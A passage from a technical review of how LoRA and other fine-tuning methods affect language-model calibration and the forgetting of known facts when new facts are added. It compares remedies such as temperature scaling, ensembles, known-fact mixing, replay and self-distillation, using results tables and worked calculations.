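The reported ECE is about eight times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, but Steele must have measured it on different examples from those used for average confidence and accuracy. On the same answers, the ECE can never be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, yet for full fine-tuning the ECE is 0.018 and the difference is 0.29. The ECE most likely comes from the training examples, whose losses the study tracked throughout. If so, the fully fine-tuned model must have been right on between 94% and 98% of them, and its low ECE would mean only that it had memorized them.

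LoRA's predictions were less peaked, but the rank-4 model was probably still overconfident. Its average confidence was 0.76 and its ECE was 0.152, so its accuracy on the examples measured must have been between 61% and 91%. An accuracy near 61% is much more likely than one near 91%, because the model's validation accuracy was 54% and its loss on the most disputed training examples rose during training. If average confidence was similar on the validation examples, all three models were overconfident on them, and the fully fine-tuned model was the most overconfident.

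In *HypeLoRA*, Trojan and Gebala (2026) trained RoBERTa on tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and found that no method was consistently best. They call the model RoBERTa-large, but they give its vector length as 768, which is the length used in the base version.

| Task | ECE, full fine-tuning | ECE, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 0.136 | 0.120 |
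| Is the review positive? (SST-2) | 0.035 | 0.046 |
| Does the sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 0.072 | 0.036 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 0.111 | 0.088 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 0.104 | 0.124 |

Only the QNLI result clearly exceeds the variation between repeated runs. Longer training had a more consistent effect. It worsened ECE in every configuration tracked during training, even while the task score was still improving.

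Trojan and Gebala tested a variant of LoRA in which a second network generates the adapter's matrices. When they froze $A$ at its random starting values and generated only $B$, ECE fell from 0.119 to 0.100 on CoLA and from 0.040 to 0.028 on SST-2, but the CoLA score also fell, from 64.4 to 60.7. They suggest that an adapter with less freedom is less able to become overconfident.

Large language models are overconfident after LoRA fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained rank-8 adapters on the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B and measured ECE from token probabilities on five multiple-choice datasets. The tuned models' accuracy ranged from 78% to 90%. If they were overconfident at every confidence level, their average confidence equals their accuracy plus their ECE, which comes to between 96% and nearly 100% on every dataset.

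On ARC-Challenge, the hard part of ARC, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.165 with LoRA and 0.298 with full fine-tuning. Average confidence was about 97% in both cases. LoRA had the lower ECE because it was right more often, 81% of the time versus 67%. The two methods also used different learning rates. These comparisons start from tuned models, so they do not show how much overconfidence existed before training.

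*Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (2025) compares Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B before and after QLoRA fine-tuning on common-sense questions. The tuned models gave their wrong answers higher probabilities than the original models did. However, only the original models had solved examples in their prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

### Training on known facts and on new ones

Calibration also depends on how much of the training data the model already knows. Wang, Shi and colleagues used the SLiCK method to sort the questions in OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and built six training sets of equal size, ranging from entirely Unknown to entirely HighlyKnown. ECE after LoRA fine-tuning rose with the share of known questions, on OpenBookQA and on two other datasets. Even replacing a fifth of the Unknown questions with known ones made calibration worse. Accuracy showed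 no regular pattern. The effect on ECE also appeared in Llama-2-13B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and in Llama-3-8B with full fine-tuning.

When the model was trained on known questions, its accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept rising. After 600 steps, its average confidence was above 85% for both right and wrong answers. When it was trained on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together, and its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.77.

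The training loss may explain this. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives one of them a probability of 0.8. It can become more confident by doubling all the scores before converting them to probabilities, which raises 0.8 to 0.94. If the more probable answer is correct, as it is for nearly every known question, the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06. If it is wrong, the loss rises from 1.61 to 2.83. Training on known questions therefore encourages higher confidence on all questions, including those the model gets wrong. Training on unknown questions discourages the same change until the model has learned their answers.

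This result is compatible with the finding that new facts do more damage than known ones, because a model can lose facts and still become better calibrated if its confidence falls along with its accuracy. The benefit of Unknown data may, however, disappear in runs long enough to teach the model the new facts, though no experiment described here tracked calibration that far. By step 600, with the batch size of two that the paper gives, the OpenBookQA model had seen about 1,200 examples. Experiments on forgetting usually continue until the model has memorized every new fact. From then on, the new facts are known facts, and further training on them should raise confidence in the same way.

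Deleting known questions does not reliably improve calibration. When the researchers removed a quarter of them, ECE improved on ARC-Challenge but got worse on OpenBookQA.

### When sampled answers stay calibrated

Agreement among sampled answers can be well calibrated even if nobody trained the model for it. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated. This held for models with half a billion and 70 billion parameters, and for both obscure factual questions and common trivia.

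Their explanation starts from the training loss. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 on many questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering that probability to 0.6 and raising the alternatives in proportion would reduce the relevant part of the average loss from

$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696 \quad\text{to}\quad -0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 \approx 0.673.$$

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type, based only on its confidence, would lower its loss on the test distribution. They conjecture that pretraining finds all such adjustments that are easy to learn. To make one, the model must be able to estimate, before it writes the first token, how likely it is to arrive at its top answer. That is plausible for a short factual answer but less so for a long calculation. Base models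 that reasoned step by step through mathematics problems were indeed poorly calibrated.

The theory also implies that training with a different objective, such as learning from preferences between answers, is one case where calibration should break. In a comparison of three related 7-billion-parameter Mistral models, the base model and an instruction-tuned version were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through preference training. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident, so a developer who starts from one cannot assume that its confidence was reliable before the adapter was added.

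The other case is training that continues after the loss on test questions has started to rise. Nakkiran and colleagues use this to explain why image classifiers are often overconfident while base language models are not. Fine-tuning on new facts carries the same risk. It uses the usual loss, but only on the trained questions, and developers often continue until the model has memorized the answers. Nothing then keeps the loss low on the thousands of other questions the model might receive. Developers could detect the problem early by tracking the loss on held-out questions. The theory does not predict good calibration on TruthfulQA, since common misconceptions are not typical of the pretraining data. The poor result for stated confidence may therefore be weak evidence about calibration on ordinary trivia.

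Agreement across prompts would be misleading when a model gives the same answer to many different questions. Pletenev and colleagues trained a model on ten facts. For any question it answered with "Alençon" under all ten prompts, agreement would be 1.0, even though that answer was almost always wrong.

A low sampling temperature can also hide uncertainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) studied errors that models make with high certainty even though they know the correct answer. It measured certainty by how little the sampled answers varied in meaning. More of Mistral's errors on questions it knew the answer to appeared certain at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. Sampling at 0.5, as in SLiCK, works for detecting knowledge, but confidence estimates based on it would tend to be too high.

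### Temperature scaling and its limits

The simplest repair for overconfidence leaves the adapter as it is and changes only the reported probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the model's scores $l_k$ by a constant $T$ before converting them:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{l_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{l_j/T}}.$$

The developer chooses the $T$ that gives the best calibration on a set of validation questions. A value above 1 lowers confidence without changing the top answer. Wang, Shi and colleagues compared this method with three others on Llama-3-8B with LoRA. In the table, dropout means averaging four passes through the model, each with a random 2% of its internal values switched off. The ensemble averages three separately fine-tuned models, and the last column refers to a form of label smoothing described below.

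| Training and test data | LoRA alone | Dropout | Ensemble | Temperature scaling | Selective smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 0.112 | 0.091 | 0.060 | 0.099 | 0.025 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.165 | 0.138 | 0.131 | 0.123 | 0.048 |
| WinoGrande, small | 0.205 | 0.178 | 0.148 | 0.154 | 0.089 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 0.148 | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.041 |
| BoolQ | 0.095 | 0.090 | 0.067 | 0.077 | 0.020 |

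Temperature scaling did surprisingly poorly in this comparison. The right temperature will always lower an overconfident model's average confidence to match its accuracy, which usually removes most of the ECE. The temperatures used here were probably poorly fitted, and a better search might have narrowed the gap to the other methods.

Even a perfect fit cannot repair errors that affect only some facts. Suppose a tuned model answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and reports a confidence of 0.9 every time. Fifty questions concern facts that the adapter left alone, and the model gets 45 of them right. The other fifty concern damaged facts, and it gets only 25 right. Overall accuracy is 70%, so the ECE is 0.20. A temperature of

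$$T = \frac{\ln(0.9/0.1)}{\ln(0.7/0.3)} \approx 2.6$$

lowers every confidence to 0.7 and brings the ECE to zero.

| Facts | Accuracy | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Damaged | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

After temperature scaling, the model is underconfident on the facts it kept and still overconfident on those it lost. Before scaling, its confidence on the kept facts was correct. The AUROC is 0.5 before and after, because scaling leaves identical scores identical, so a user still cannot tell which answers to distrust. Fixing this would require a different temperature for each group, and therefore a way to identify the lost facts.

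A temperature fitted on one kind of question may also fail on another. Wang, Shi and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with written answers, fitted a temperature on the same data, and tested it on OpenBookQA. The temperature raised ECE from 0.08 to 0.548. The model answered 65% of these questions correctly, and since confidence cannot exceed 1, overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 0.35. The temperature must therefore have made the model severely underconfident. After training on HotpotQA, the same procedure raised ECE on OpenBookQA from 0.127 to 0.407. In both cases, they had fitted the temperature on the geometric mean of several token probabilities but tested it on the probability of a single token.

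### Ensembles, Bayesian adapters and selective smoothing

An ensemble can lower confidence on some questions and leave it high on others. It averages the probabilities of $K$ models,

$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(y \mid x).$$

If three adapters each assign a probability of 0.9 to a different answer, the average for any one answer is at most about 0.37, whereas it stays at 0.9 if all three agree. Averaging would help with damaged facts if adapters trained from different random starts damaged them in different ways. It would not help if they all drifted towards the same wrong answer, which is possible because they share the frozen model and the training data. On OpenBookQA the ensemble also raised accuracy from 84.8% to 88.0%, but it needs three sets of weights and three passes for every question.

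A Bayesian adapter aims for a similar effect with a single training run. Wang, Shi and colleagues mention a method of this kind that Yang and others proposed in 2023, known as Laplace-LoRA, but did not test it. A Laplace approximation treats the trained adapter weights $\hat\theta$ as the centre of a range of plausible values,

$$\theta \sim \mathcal{N}(\hat\theta, H^{-1}),$$

where $H$ holds the second derivatives of the training loss, plus a term for the values considered plausible beforehand. If changing a weight would hardly affect the loss, the data have not settled its value, and its range is wide. The model then averages its predictions over the whole range.

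For a choice between two answers, let $s$ be the difference between their scores and $v$ its variance over the plausible weights. The averaged probability of the favourite is approximately

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

With $s = 3$ and no uncertainty, the probability is 0.95. With a variance of $v = 9$, it is 0.80. The square root acts as a separate temperature for each question. This provides the correction needed in the example with damaged facts, provided that those facts have a larger variance than the others. Nakkiran and colleagues note that Bayesian and related methods have often improved calibration, but that general finding does not establish whether the variance is larger for forgotten facts.

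Selective smoothing, which Wang, Shi and colleagues call CogCalib, acts during training. Ordinary label smoothing replaces the target probability of 1 for the correct token with

$$1 - \epsilon + \frac{\epsilon}{K},$$

where $K$ is now the number of possible tokens, and shares the remainder among the others. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a confidence much above 0.9 increases the loss, so the model has no reason to approach 1. CogCalib adds such a penalty only for examples that the model already knows. To identify them, it checks whether the loss on the example is below a threshold, which it updates as training proceeds.

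The method had the lowest ECE in every row of the comparison, and its accuracy was about the same as LoRA alone or slightly higher. It also did better on unfamiliar tests. After training on HotpotQA, ECE on OpenBookQA was 0.054 instead of 0.127. Part of that improvement came from higher accuracy (67% instead of 59%).

Restricting the penalty to known examples matters when fine-tuning is meant to add facts. When the researchers applied calibration penalties to Unknown medical questions, accuracy on other tasks consistently fell. CogCalib would train a new fact normally until the model had learned it, then apply the penalty. But the threshold is less reliable for written answers than for multiple choice. On HotpotQA it misclassified about 9% of Unknown examples as known, so some new facts would receive the penalty while the model was still learning them.

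## Mixing known facts and paraphrases into the training data

Developers can also limit the side effects by changing the training data. They can add facts the model already knows, so that training keeps reinforcing correct answers to familiar questions, or they can add paraphrases of the new questions. Pletenev and colleagues tried both with their rank-1 adapter and called adding known facts "a winning strategy". Their results support that claim for some mixtures but contradict it for others.

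### Known facts and paraphrases with a rank-1 adapter

For each new fact, the group added one or ten HighlyKnown facts, or one or ten paraphrases of the question, written by Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The known facts came from the group's own DBpedia questions or from TriviaQA. The group expected both additions to connect a new fact to related knowledge, such as what the model already knows about capitals and countries, but did not test this directly. The table shows the negative shift for each mixture.

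| New facts | Nothing added | 1 known each | 10 known each | 1 paraphrase each | 10 paraphrases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.054 | 0.118 | 0.056 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.245 | 0.181 | 0.158 | 0.154 | 0.187 |
| 50 | 0.148 | 0.138 | 0.160 | 0.159 | 0.174 |
| 100 | 0.172 | 0.151 | 0.181 | 0.154 | 0.204 |
| 500 | 0.195 | 0.191 | 0.213 | 0.194 | 0.250 |
| 3,000 | 0.235 | 0.202 | 0.149 | 0.230 | 0.253 |

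With ten or more new facts, adding one known fact for each new one always lowered the negative shift and raised the positive shift, though the differences were tiny at 500. Adding ten known facts for each new one reduced the negative shift at ten new facts, but more than doubled it at one and made it somewhat worse at 50, 100 and 500. Adding ten paraphrases of each new fact gave the worst result at 10, 50, 100 and 500 new facts. In the Mistral runs with a single new fact, ten paraphrases produced a smaller negative shift than ten known facts (0.114 against 0.146) and a larger positive shift.

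Adding known facts usually increased the number of complete losses, meaning facts that fell from HighlyKnown to Unknown. With ten new facts, there were 409 complete losses without additions, 709 with one known fact per new fact, and 512 with ten, even though the negative shift fell in both cases. With 100 new facts, complete losses rose from 314 to 425 with one known fact each and to 618 with ten. Only the run with 50 new facts and one known fact each had fewer complete losses than its counterpart without additions (275 instead of 392).

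With 3,000 new facts, damage was lowest (0.149) when the training data included ten known facts for each new one, but the model learned only 48% of the new facts. It saw each new fact ten times, the same as without known facts. However, about 2,060 updates separated one appearance from the next, compared with 188 without known facts, so the model had more time to forget what it had just learned. With ten paraphrases of each new fact instead, it learned 99%.

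A likely reason for the low damage is that some of the known training facts were also test questions. The run used 30,000 known facts, and the test set has only 2,732, so the training data could have contained all of them. Learning fewer facts cannot be the only reason, because the run still learned about 1,440 new facts, and a run that learned just 500 had a negative shift of 0.195.

Kaplan and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on held-out known facts. Half of their training examples were known facts, yet LoRA prevented at most about a third of the forgetting. Adding known facts may therefore protect those facts more than the rest of the model's knowledge.

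### The cost on other benchmarks

The benchmark scores also favour small additions. The original model scored 0.677 on MMLU and 0.382 on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA (MC1).

| Test and number of new facts | Nothing added | 1 known each | 10 known each | 1 paraphrase each | 10 paraphrases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 10 | 0.615 | 0.627 | 0.653 | 0.610 | 0.624 |
| MMLU, 500 | 0.649 | 0.655 | 0.554 | 0.653 | 0.566 |
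| MMLU, 3,000 | 0.579 | 0.623 | 0.554 | 0.605 | 0.441 |
| TruthfulQA, 10 | 0.305 | 0.310 | 0.319 | 0.343 | 0.332 |
| TruthfulQA, 500 | 0.290 | 0.297 | 0.296 | 0.322 | 0.343 |
| TruthfulQA, 3,000 | 0.294 | 0.257 | 0.263 | 0.319 | 0.305 |

Adding one known fact per new fact raised the MMLU score at every size from ten new facts up, although the gains at 100 and 500 are only about as large as the measurement error. At 500 new facts, adding ten known facts or ten paraphrases per new fact lowered the score by around nine points. Two of the scores are 0.554, so one could be a copying error, but the paraphrase run at 500 shows a similar loss. With 3,000 new facts and ten paraphrases each, the score was almost 24 points below that of the original model.

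Paraphrases preserved TruthfulQA performance better than known facts did. The MC1 score was higher with paraphrases than without additions in 11 of 12 runs, though it always stayed below the original 0.382. Adding ten known facts per new fact lowered the score at four of the six sizes. No single mixture did best on both tests.

Adding known facts also reduced answer concentration in some runs. With 50 new facts, adding one known fact for each raised the number of distinct answers from 37,394 to 52,253, more than the original model gave. The same ratio did not help with ten new facts.

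### More data also means more training

Ten additions per fact make the training set eleven times as large. Pletenev and colleagues kept the number of epochs at ten, so the larger runs also made about eleven times as many weight updates. With 3,000 new facts, the number rose from about 1,880 to 20,630. Their comparison therefore does not separate the effect of the additions from that of longer training.

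Some runs have similar numbers of updates but very different mixtures, which makes it possible to roughly separate the effect of the mixture from that of the number of updates. The update counts in the table are based on the group's batch size of 16.

| Updates | New facts | Known facts per new fact | Negative shift | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 | 10 | 0.158 | 0.653 |
| 70 | 50 | 1 | 0.138 | 0.675 |
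| 70 | 100 | 0 | 0.172 | 0.663 |
| 350 | 50 | 10 | 0.160 | 0.658 |
| 320 | 500 | 0 | 0.195 | 0.649 |
| 690 | 100 | 10 | 0.181 | 0.659 |
| 630 | 500 | 1 | 0.191 | 0.655 |
| 3,440 | 500 | 10 | 0.213 | 0.554 |
| 3,750 | 3,000 | 1 | 0.202 | 0.623 |

In these runs, the amount of training seems to matter at least as much as the proportion of known facts. The damage tends to grow with the number of updates, and runs with a similar number of updates often do similar damage even when one has five or ten times as many new facts as another. Two runs do not fit this pattern. Among the runs without additions, the one with ten new facts did the most damage, even though it had only about ten updates. The longest run with known facts had a low negative shift, possibly because it trained on test questions.

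The number of updates cannot explain the damage from training on a single new fact. Adding ten known facts doubled the damage and adding ten paraphrases instead did much less harm, yet training took about ten updates in all three cases. The known facts probably did more to teach the model a new way of answering, because they have different answers while the paraphrases all share one.

Dang and colleagues found separate evidence that more updates do more harm. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5-1.5B on question-and-answer text about invented people, changing all the weights. When every birth year in the text was new to the model, accuracy on known birth years was about 10 points lower than after training on known facts only. Reducing the batch size from 16 to 1, which greatly increases the number of updates, widened this gap to 40 points.

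### Why each type of fact needs some known examples

How the known facts are distributed over types of question may matter more than how many there are. Dang and colleagues used full fine-tuning on facts about invented people and found that new facts do the most harm when the training data contain no known examples of the same attribute. They replaced between 5% and 100% of the examples for one attribute with new facts, then either kept the remaining known examples in the data (KeepKnown) or deleted them (RemoveKnown).

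RemoveKnown involved fewer updates, because the training set was smaller, so longer training cannot explain why it did more harm.

Including known examples about an attribute in the training data can protect a model's existing knowledge of it. When all examples for one attribute were new, accuracy on known facts about that attribute fell by an average of 54% relative to a model trained only on known facts. It fell by about 3% for the other three attributes, which still had known examples in the training data. On real-world questions, which had no examples in the training data, accuracy fell by 18%. Qwen2.5-32B followed the same pattern, with drops of 74%, 3% and 10%.

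The training loss may explain this. The invented people have 50 possible majors. If the model has no information about a person, the best it can do at first is spread its probability over all the majors, which gives a loss of $\ln 50 \approx 3.9$. Ignoring the name doesn't raise the loss in this case. If a share $k$ of the people are known, a model that ignores names also misses the answers it could have retrieved, and its average loss rises by as much as $3.9k$. With 20% known people, the increase is as much as 0.78, which training can avoid by preserving the model's use of names. With no known people, using names doesn't lower the loss until the model starts to memorize the new people individually. This agrees with the group's measurements, in which attention to the name fell faster under RemoveKnown.

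### Putting known facts last

If known facts restore attention to names, placing them at the end of training could help. Dang and colleagues call this method KnownPatch. The model first trains on new facts of all four types and then on a smaller set of known ones, which make up 5%, 10% or 20% of the data. For comparison, the group trained another model on the same examples in random order.

With 20% known facts at the end, accuracy on known facts about the invented people was close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and accuracy on real-world questions was slightly higher. The model with the random order did worse on both. Even 5% at the end worked much better than 5% spread through the training data. The method also helped with an attribute for which the final stage contained no known examples, so the benefit can't come only from rehearsing one type of question.

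Zheng, Cai and colleagues found a similar recovery in their experiment on spurious forgetting, where brief retraining on half of the old questions also restored the answers to the other half. The final stage of KnownPatch may restore the model's access to old facts that the earlier stage had left mostly intact.

It is uncertain whether KnownPatch's results carry over to LoRA, because the experiments used full fine-tuning. It is also unclear how many new facts the model retains after the final stage, because the reported comparisons concern known facts. The usual three epochs taught the model only about half of the new facts to begin with.

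### Replaying ordinary text

A developer can also mix in ordinary text, which doesn't require a list of facts the model already knows. In *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B to memorize 2,000 new facts, then trained it on a second dataset and tested it on the original 2,000. They used LoRA only as a comparison method.

When a model was trained on new facts from TriviaQA and then on a second set of new facts, it recalled an average of 40% of the first set. The standard remedy, replay, mixes some of the earlier examples into the later training. When the second dataset was LAMA, a collection of factual statements, replaying a tenth of the TriviaQA facts raised their recall from 8% to 35%. With mathematics, code or chat data instead, recall after replay was at least 93%. Replay may help less when the second dataset is also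 factual because facts are largely independent, so replaying one does little to preserve another.

Passages of general text worked much better than replayed facts. Adding two passages for every new fact in the second stage raised average recall of the TriviaQA facts from 40% to 91%, but the same kind of text in the first stage lowered it to 9%. Random words raised recall to 51% in the first stage and lowered it to 22% in the second.

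The group also tested facts that Llama-3-8B had known before any fine-tuning. This test is closer to the situation of a developer who adds facts once. The table shows how many of these facts the model still answered correctly after training, averaged over three sets of new facts. PopQA is a question set that covers many obscure subjects.

| Text mixed with the new facts | Known TriviaQA facts | Known PopQA facts |
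|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 30% |
| Web pages (FineWeb) | 56% | 54% |
| Knowledge-rich web text (Knowledge Pile) | 55% | 52% |
| Scientific papers (ArXiv) | 63% | 59% |
| Random words | 22% | 27% |

Scientific papers helped most, but they are unlikely to contain many answers to trivia questions, so the added text probably does not work by repeating the facts. When the new data were not facts, adding text mostly made forgetting worse. After training on chat data, for example, the model retained 57% of the TriviaQA facts without added text but only 18% to 26% with it.

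Chen, Geng and colleagues explain the benefit in terms of gradients, which give the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If $g_{old}$ and $g_{new}$ are the gradients for the old and new facts, a small training step of size $\eta$ on the new facts changes the loss on the old ones by about

$$-\eta\, g_{new}\cdot g_{old}.$$

The loss on the first facts rises if the two gradients point in opposing directions. Added text contributes its own gradient, which can make the combined step less harmful. This account is incomplete because the model had memorized the first facts almost perfectly, so their gradient would be close to zero and the formula would predict hardly any forgetting in the first steps.

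The same study gives two reasons for caution. First, the group trained until the loss was almost zero to provoke forgetting, and the models were badly damaged even with the best mixtures. Their MMLU scores were between 21% and 27% with random words in the first stage and general text in the second, and below 20% without either. Guessing would score 25%. Second, gentler training may achieve much of the same benefit. When the group trained Mistral-7B at a fifth of the learning rate they used for Llama, it retained 83% of its TriviaQA facts without any added text. Adding text lowered this to about 81%.

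LoRA preserved old facts almost as well as mixing did. Across three sets of new facts in the second stage, Llama retained 83% of the TriviaQA facts when the group trained it with LoRA adapters, 88% with the combined mixture, and 38% with neither. LoRA's advantage was larger than in the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, but here the model had also learned the old facts through fine-tuning.

Adding general text makes training longer. If replayed text makes up a share $\rho$ of the training steps, the number of steps grows by a factor of $1/(1-\rho)$, so adding two passages per new fact triples it. Known facts slowed down learning of the new material in the run with 3,000 new facts, but Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that general text can improve it. They pretrained models with 150 million parameters on web text, then fine-tuned them on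 a small amount of mathematics, code or instructions. With the best share of replayed web text, the models learned as much as they would have from 1.09 to 1.87 times as much new data without replay. Replay also reduced forgetting of the web text.

Replay helped most when the pretraining data had included none of the new material. In larger tests, replaying instruction data raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's accuracy on web navigation by up to 4.5%, and replaying general text raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on questions in Basque by up to 2%. The original training data were not available, so the researchers used similar public data. None of these tests measured memorization of individual facts. Kotha and Liang suggest, as one explanation, that replay keeps a model from overfitting to a small sample. This would matter less to a developer who wants the model to memorize the sample.

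### Starting with partly known facts

The order of training can also depend on what the model is ready to learn. Gekhman and colleagues found that training on MaybeKnown facts gave the best overall accuracy. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, turned this into a two-round method and tested it with rank-64 LoRA adapters on Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. The first round uses only MaybeKnown facts. The researchers then relabel all 169,164 facts in their training collection and run a second round on those that are now MaybeKnown, including facts that have just improved and facts that the first round weakened. The second round also includes a fifth of the facts that are now HighlyKnown.

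Test accuracy for Qwen2-7B rose from 29.9% to 33.0% after the first round and 33.8% after the second. For LLaMA3-8B, it rose from 31.6% to 39.2% and then 39.6%. Training for more epochs in the first round did not produce the second round's additional gain, and a third round brought no further improvement.

The second round also recovered some of the accuracy lost in the first. On test facts Qwen2-7B had originally known well, accuracy rose from 85.0% to 86.9%. Most of this improvement came from retraining on facts that had slipped from HighlyKnown to MaybeKnown. When the second round replayed no HighlyKnown facts, accuracy was 86.8% with the slipped facts and 85.7% without them.

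The method mainly makes a model more reliable on facts it already partly knows. It taught Qwen2-7B very few new facts, although Li and colleagues present it as a way to widen the range of facts a model can learn. After the first round, only 3.4% of the Unknown facts had a better label. Of the WeaklyKnown and Unknown facts combined, 11% had improved, but about 5% moved up to MaybeKnown by chance when the group tested the original model twice without training it. The two rounds reduced the number of WeaklyKnown and Unknown facts from 97,841 to 97,185.

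### Choosing what to add

For a LoRA adapter, the best-supported mixture is one known fact per new fact. *Projection-Adaptive LoRA* (*PALoRA*, 2026) uses three and cites Pletenev and colleagues for this ratio, but they report results only for one and ten known facts per new fact. Adding more known facts requires either more updates or fewer appearances of each new fact. For example, doubling the training set and halving the number of epochs keeps the number of updates constant, but each new fact appears half as often. Testing the model on the new facts after every epoch and stopping once it has learned them is safer than fixing the number of epochs in advance.

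The known facts should cover every type of question in the new data. That is impossible for, say, internal product codes, because the model knows none of them. The results of Dang and colleagues suggest two substitutes. The questions about codes can be worded differently from ordinary questions about products, since the damage spreads through shared wording. Training can also end with known facts of other types, which helped even with an attribute those facts did not cover. General text is another option if the new data are facts, but the results for chat and mathematics data are a reason not to add it to every fine-tuning run.

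Whether known facts should come last in LoRA training is still untested. A developer can test this with little extra work by saving the adapter before the final stage and comparing it with the final adapter on the new facts and on known facts that are not in the training data.

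## Training methods that protect existing knowledge

Developers can also keep the same data and change the training method, either by penalizing unwanted changes or by limiting which weights can change. The strongest published result comes from self-distillation. Kaplan and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-1.5B with full fine-tuning, using the 8,000 known and 8,000 new facts from their experiments on forgetting.

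### Self-distillation

Self-distillation keeps the model close to an earlier copy of itself. It has three steps:

1. Train the model on the known facts alone for one epoch, so that it learns the question format.
2. Save a frozen copy of the model, known as the teacher.
3. Continue training on known and new facts together, and penalize the model when its output probabilities on the training questions differ from the teacher's.

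The loss in the third step is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{task} + \lambda\,\frac{\tau^2}{|M|}\sum_{j\in M} KL\bigl(p^{\tau}_{teacher,\,j}\,\|\,p^{\tau}_{model,\,j}\bigr).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{task}$ is the ordinary loss on the correct answers, $M$ is the set of token positions, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The temperature $\tau$ applies to both models' scores, as in temperature scaling. A value below 1 makes both distributions more peaked, so the penalty depends mostly on the tokens to which the teacher gives high probability. The group used $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$.

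The results depended on when the teacher copy was saved. With the original model as the teacher, the student learned new facts more slowly and did worse on held-out known facts than with any later copy. The original model had not learned the question format, so the penalty probably made the format harder to learn too. Among copies saved after the first epoch, later ones gave less protection.

The model can learn new facts even when the teacher gives them a low probability. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the teacher gives the correct one a probability of 0.01. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 1$, the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of $(1 + 0.01)/2 = 0.505$, the average of the training target and the teacher's probability. With $\tau = 0.5$, the loss is lowest at about 0.63. In both cases the correct answer becomes the more likely one, whereas ordinary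 fine-tuning keeps pushing its probability towards 1.

The calculation also suggests that training could leave the model underconfident about what it has just learned, since it would give new answers a probability near 0.6 but get over 90% of them right. Kaplan and colleagues measured accuracy but not calibration, so a developer who relies on token probabilities should check for underconfidence.

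The next table compares self-distillation with other methods on the same data. Each of the others appears at its best setting.

| Method | Accuracy on held-out known facts | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain full fine-tuning | 0.780 | 0.946 |
| Weight decay | 0.804 | 0.909 |
| Penalty on distance from a saved copy's weights | 0.809 | 0.949 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.826 | 0.948 |
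| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.834 | 0.948 |
| Self-distillation | 0.908 | 0.934 |

From a peak of about 0.93 early in training, held-out accuracy fell about 2 points with self-distillation and 15 points with plain fine-tuning. On the new facts, self-distillation scored little more than one point lower than plain fine-tuning.

Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero, and the distance penalty pulls them towards their values in a saved copy. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) tries to be more selective by adding

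$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

to the loss. Here $\theta_i^*$ is the old value of weight $i$, and $F_i$ is the average squared derivative of the log-probability of old answers with respect to that weight. Weights that strongly affect the old answers therefore cost more to change. Computing $F_i$ requires the old training data. The researchers did not have the pretraining data, so they used a sample of known facts instead, which may have put EWC at a disadvantage. A much stronger EWC penalty raised held-out accuracy to 0.869, but the model then learned only 44% of the new facts.

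Self-distillation also worked on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Held-out accuracy ended at about 95%, only 2 to 3 points below models trained without new facts. With plain fine-tuning, it ended at 85% to 86%. The benefit was larger for MaybeKnown facts. In the 1.5B model, accuracy on these fell from about 64% to 43% with plain fine-tuning but only to 58% with self-distillation. Self-distillation did not help with WeaklyKnown facts.

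### Why limiting outputs works better than limiting weights

Kaplan and colleagues returned to their 10,000 invented place names to find out why self-distillation, which penalizes changes in the model's outputs, did so much better. They compared it with a penalty of matched strength on distance from a saved copy's weights. Held-out accuracy fell by about 10 points with the weight penalty, about as much as with plain fine-tuning, and by about 3 points with self-distillation.

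The memory model of interference offers an explanation. A training step on a new subject $x_j$ with answer $a_j$ changes the memory by a matrix of size

$$\|\Delta W\| = \eta\,\|u_{a_j} - \bar u_j\|\,\|k_{x_j}\|.$$

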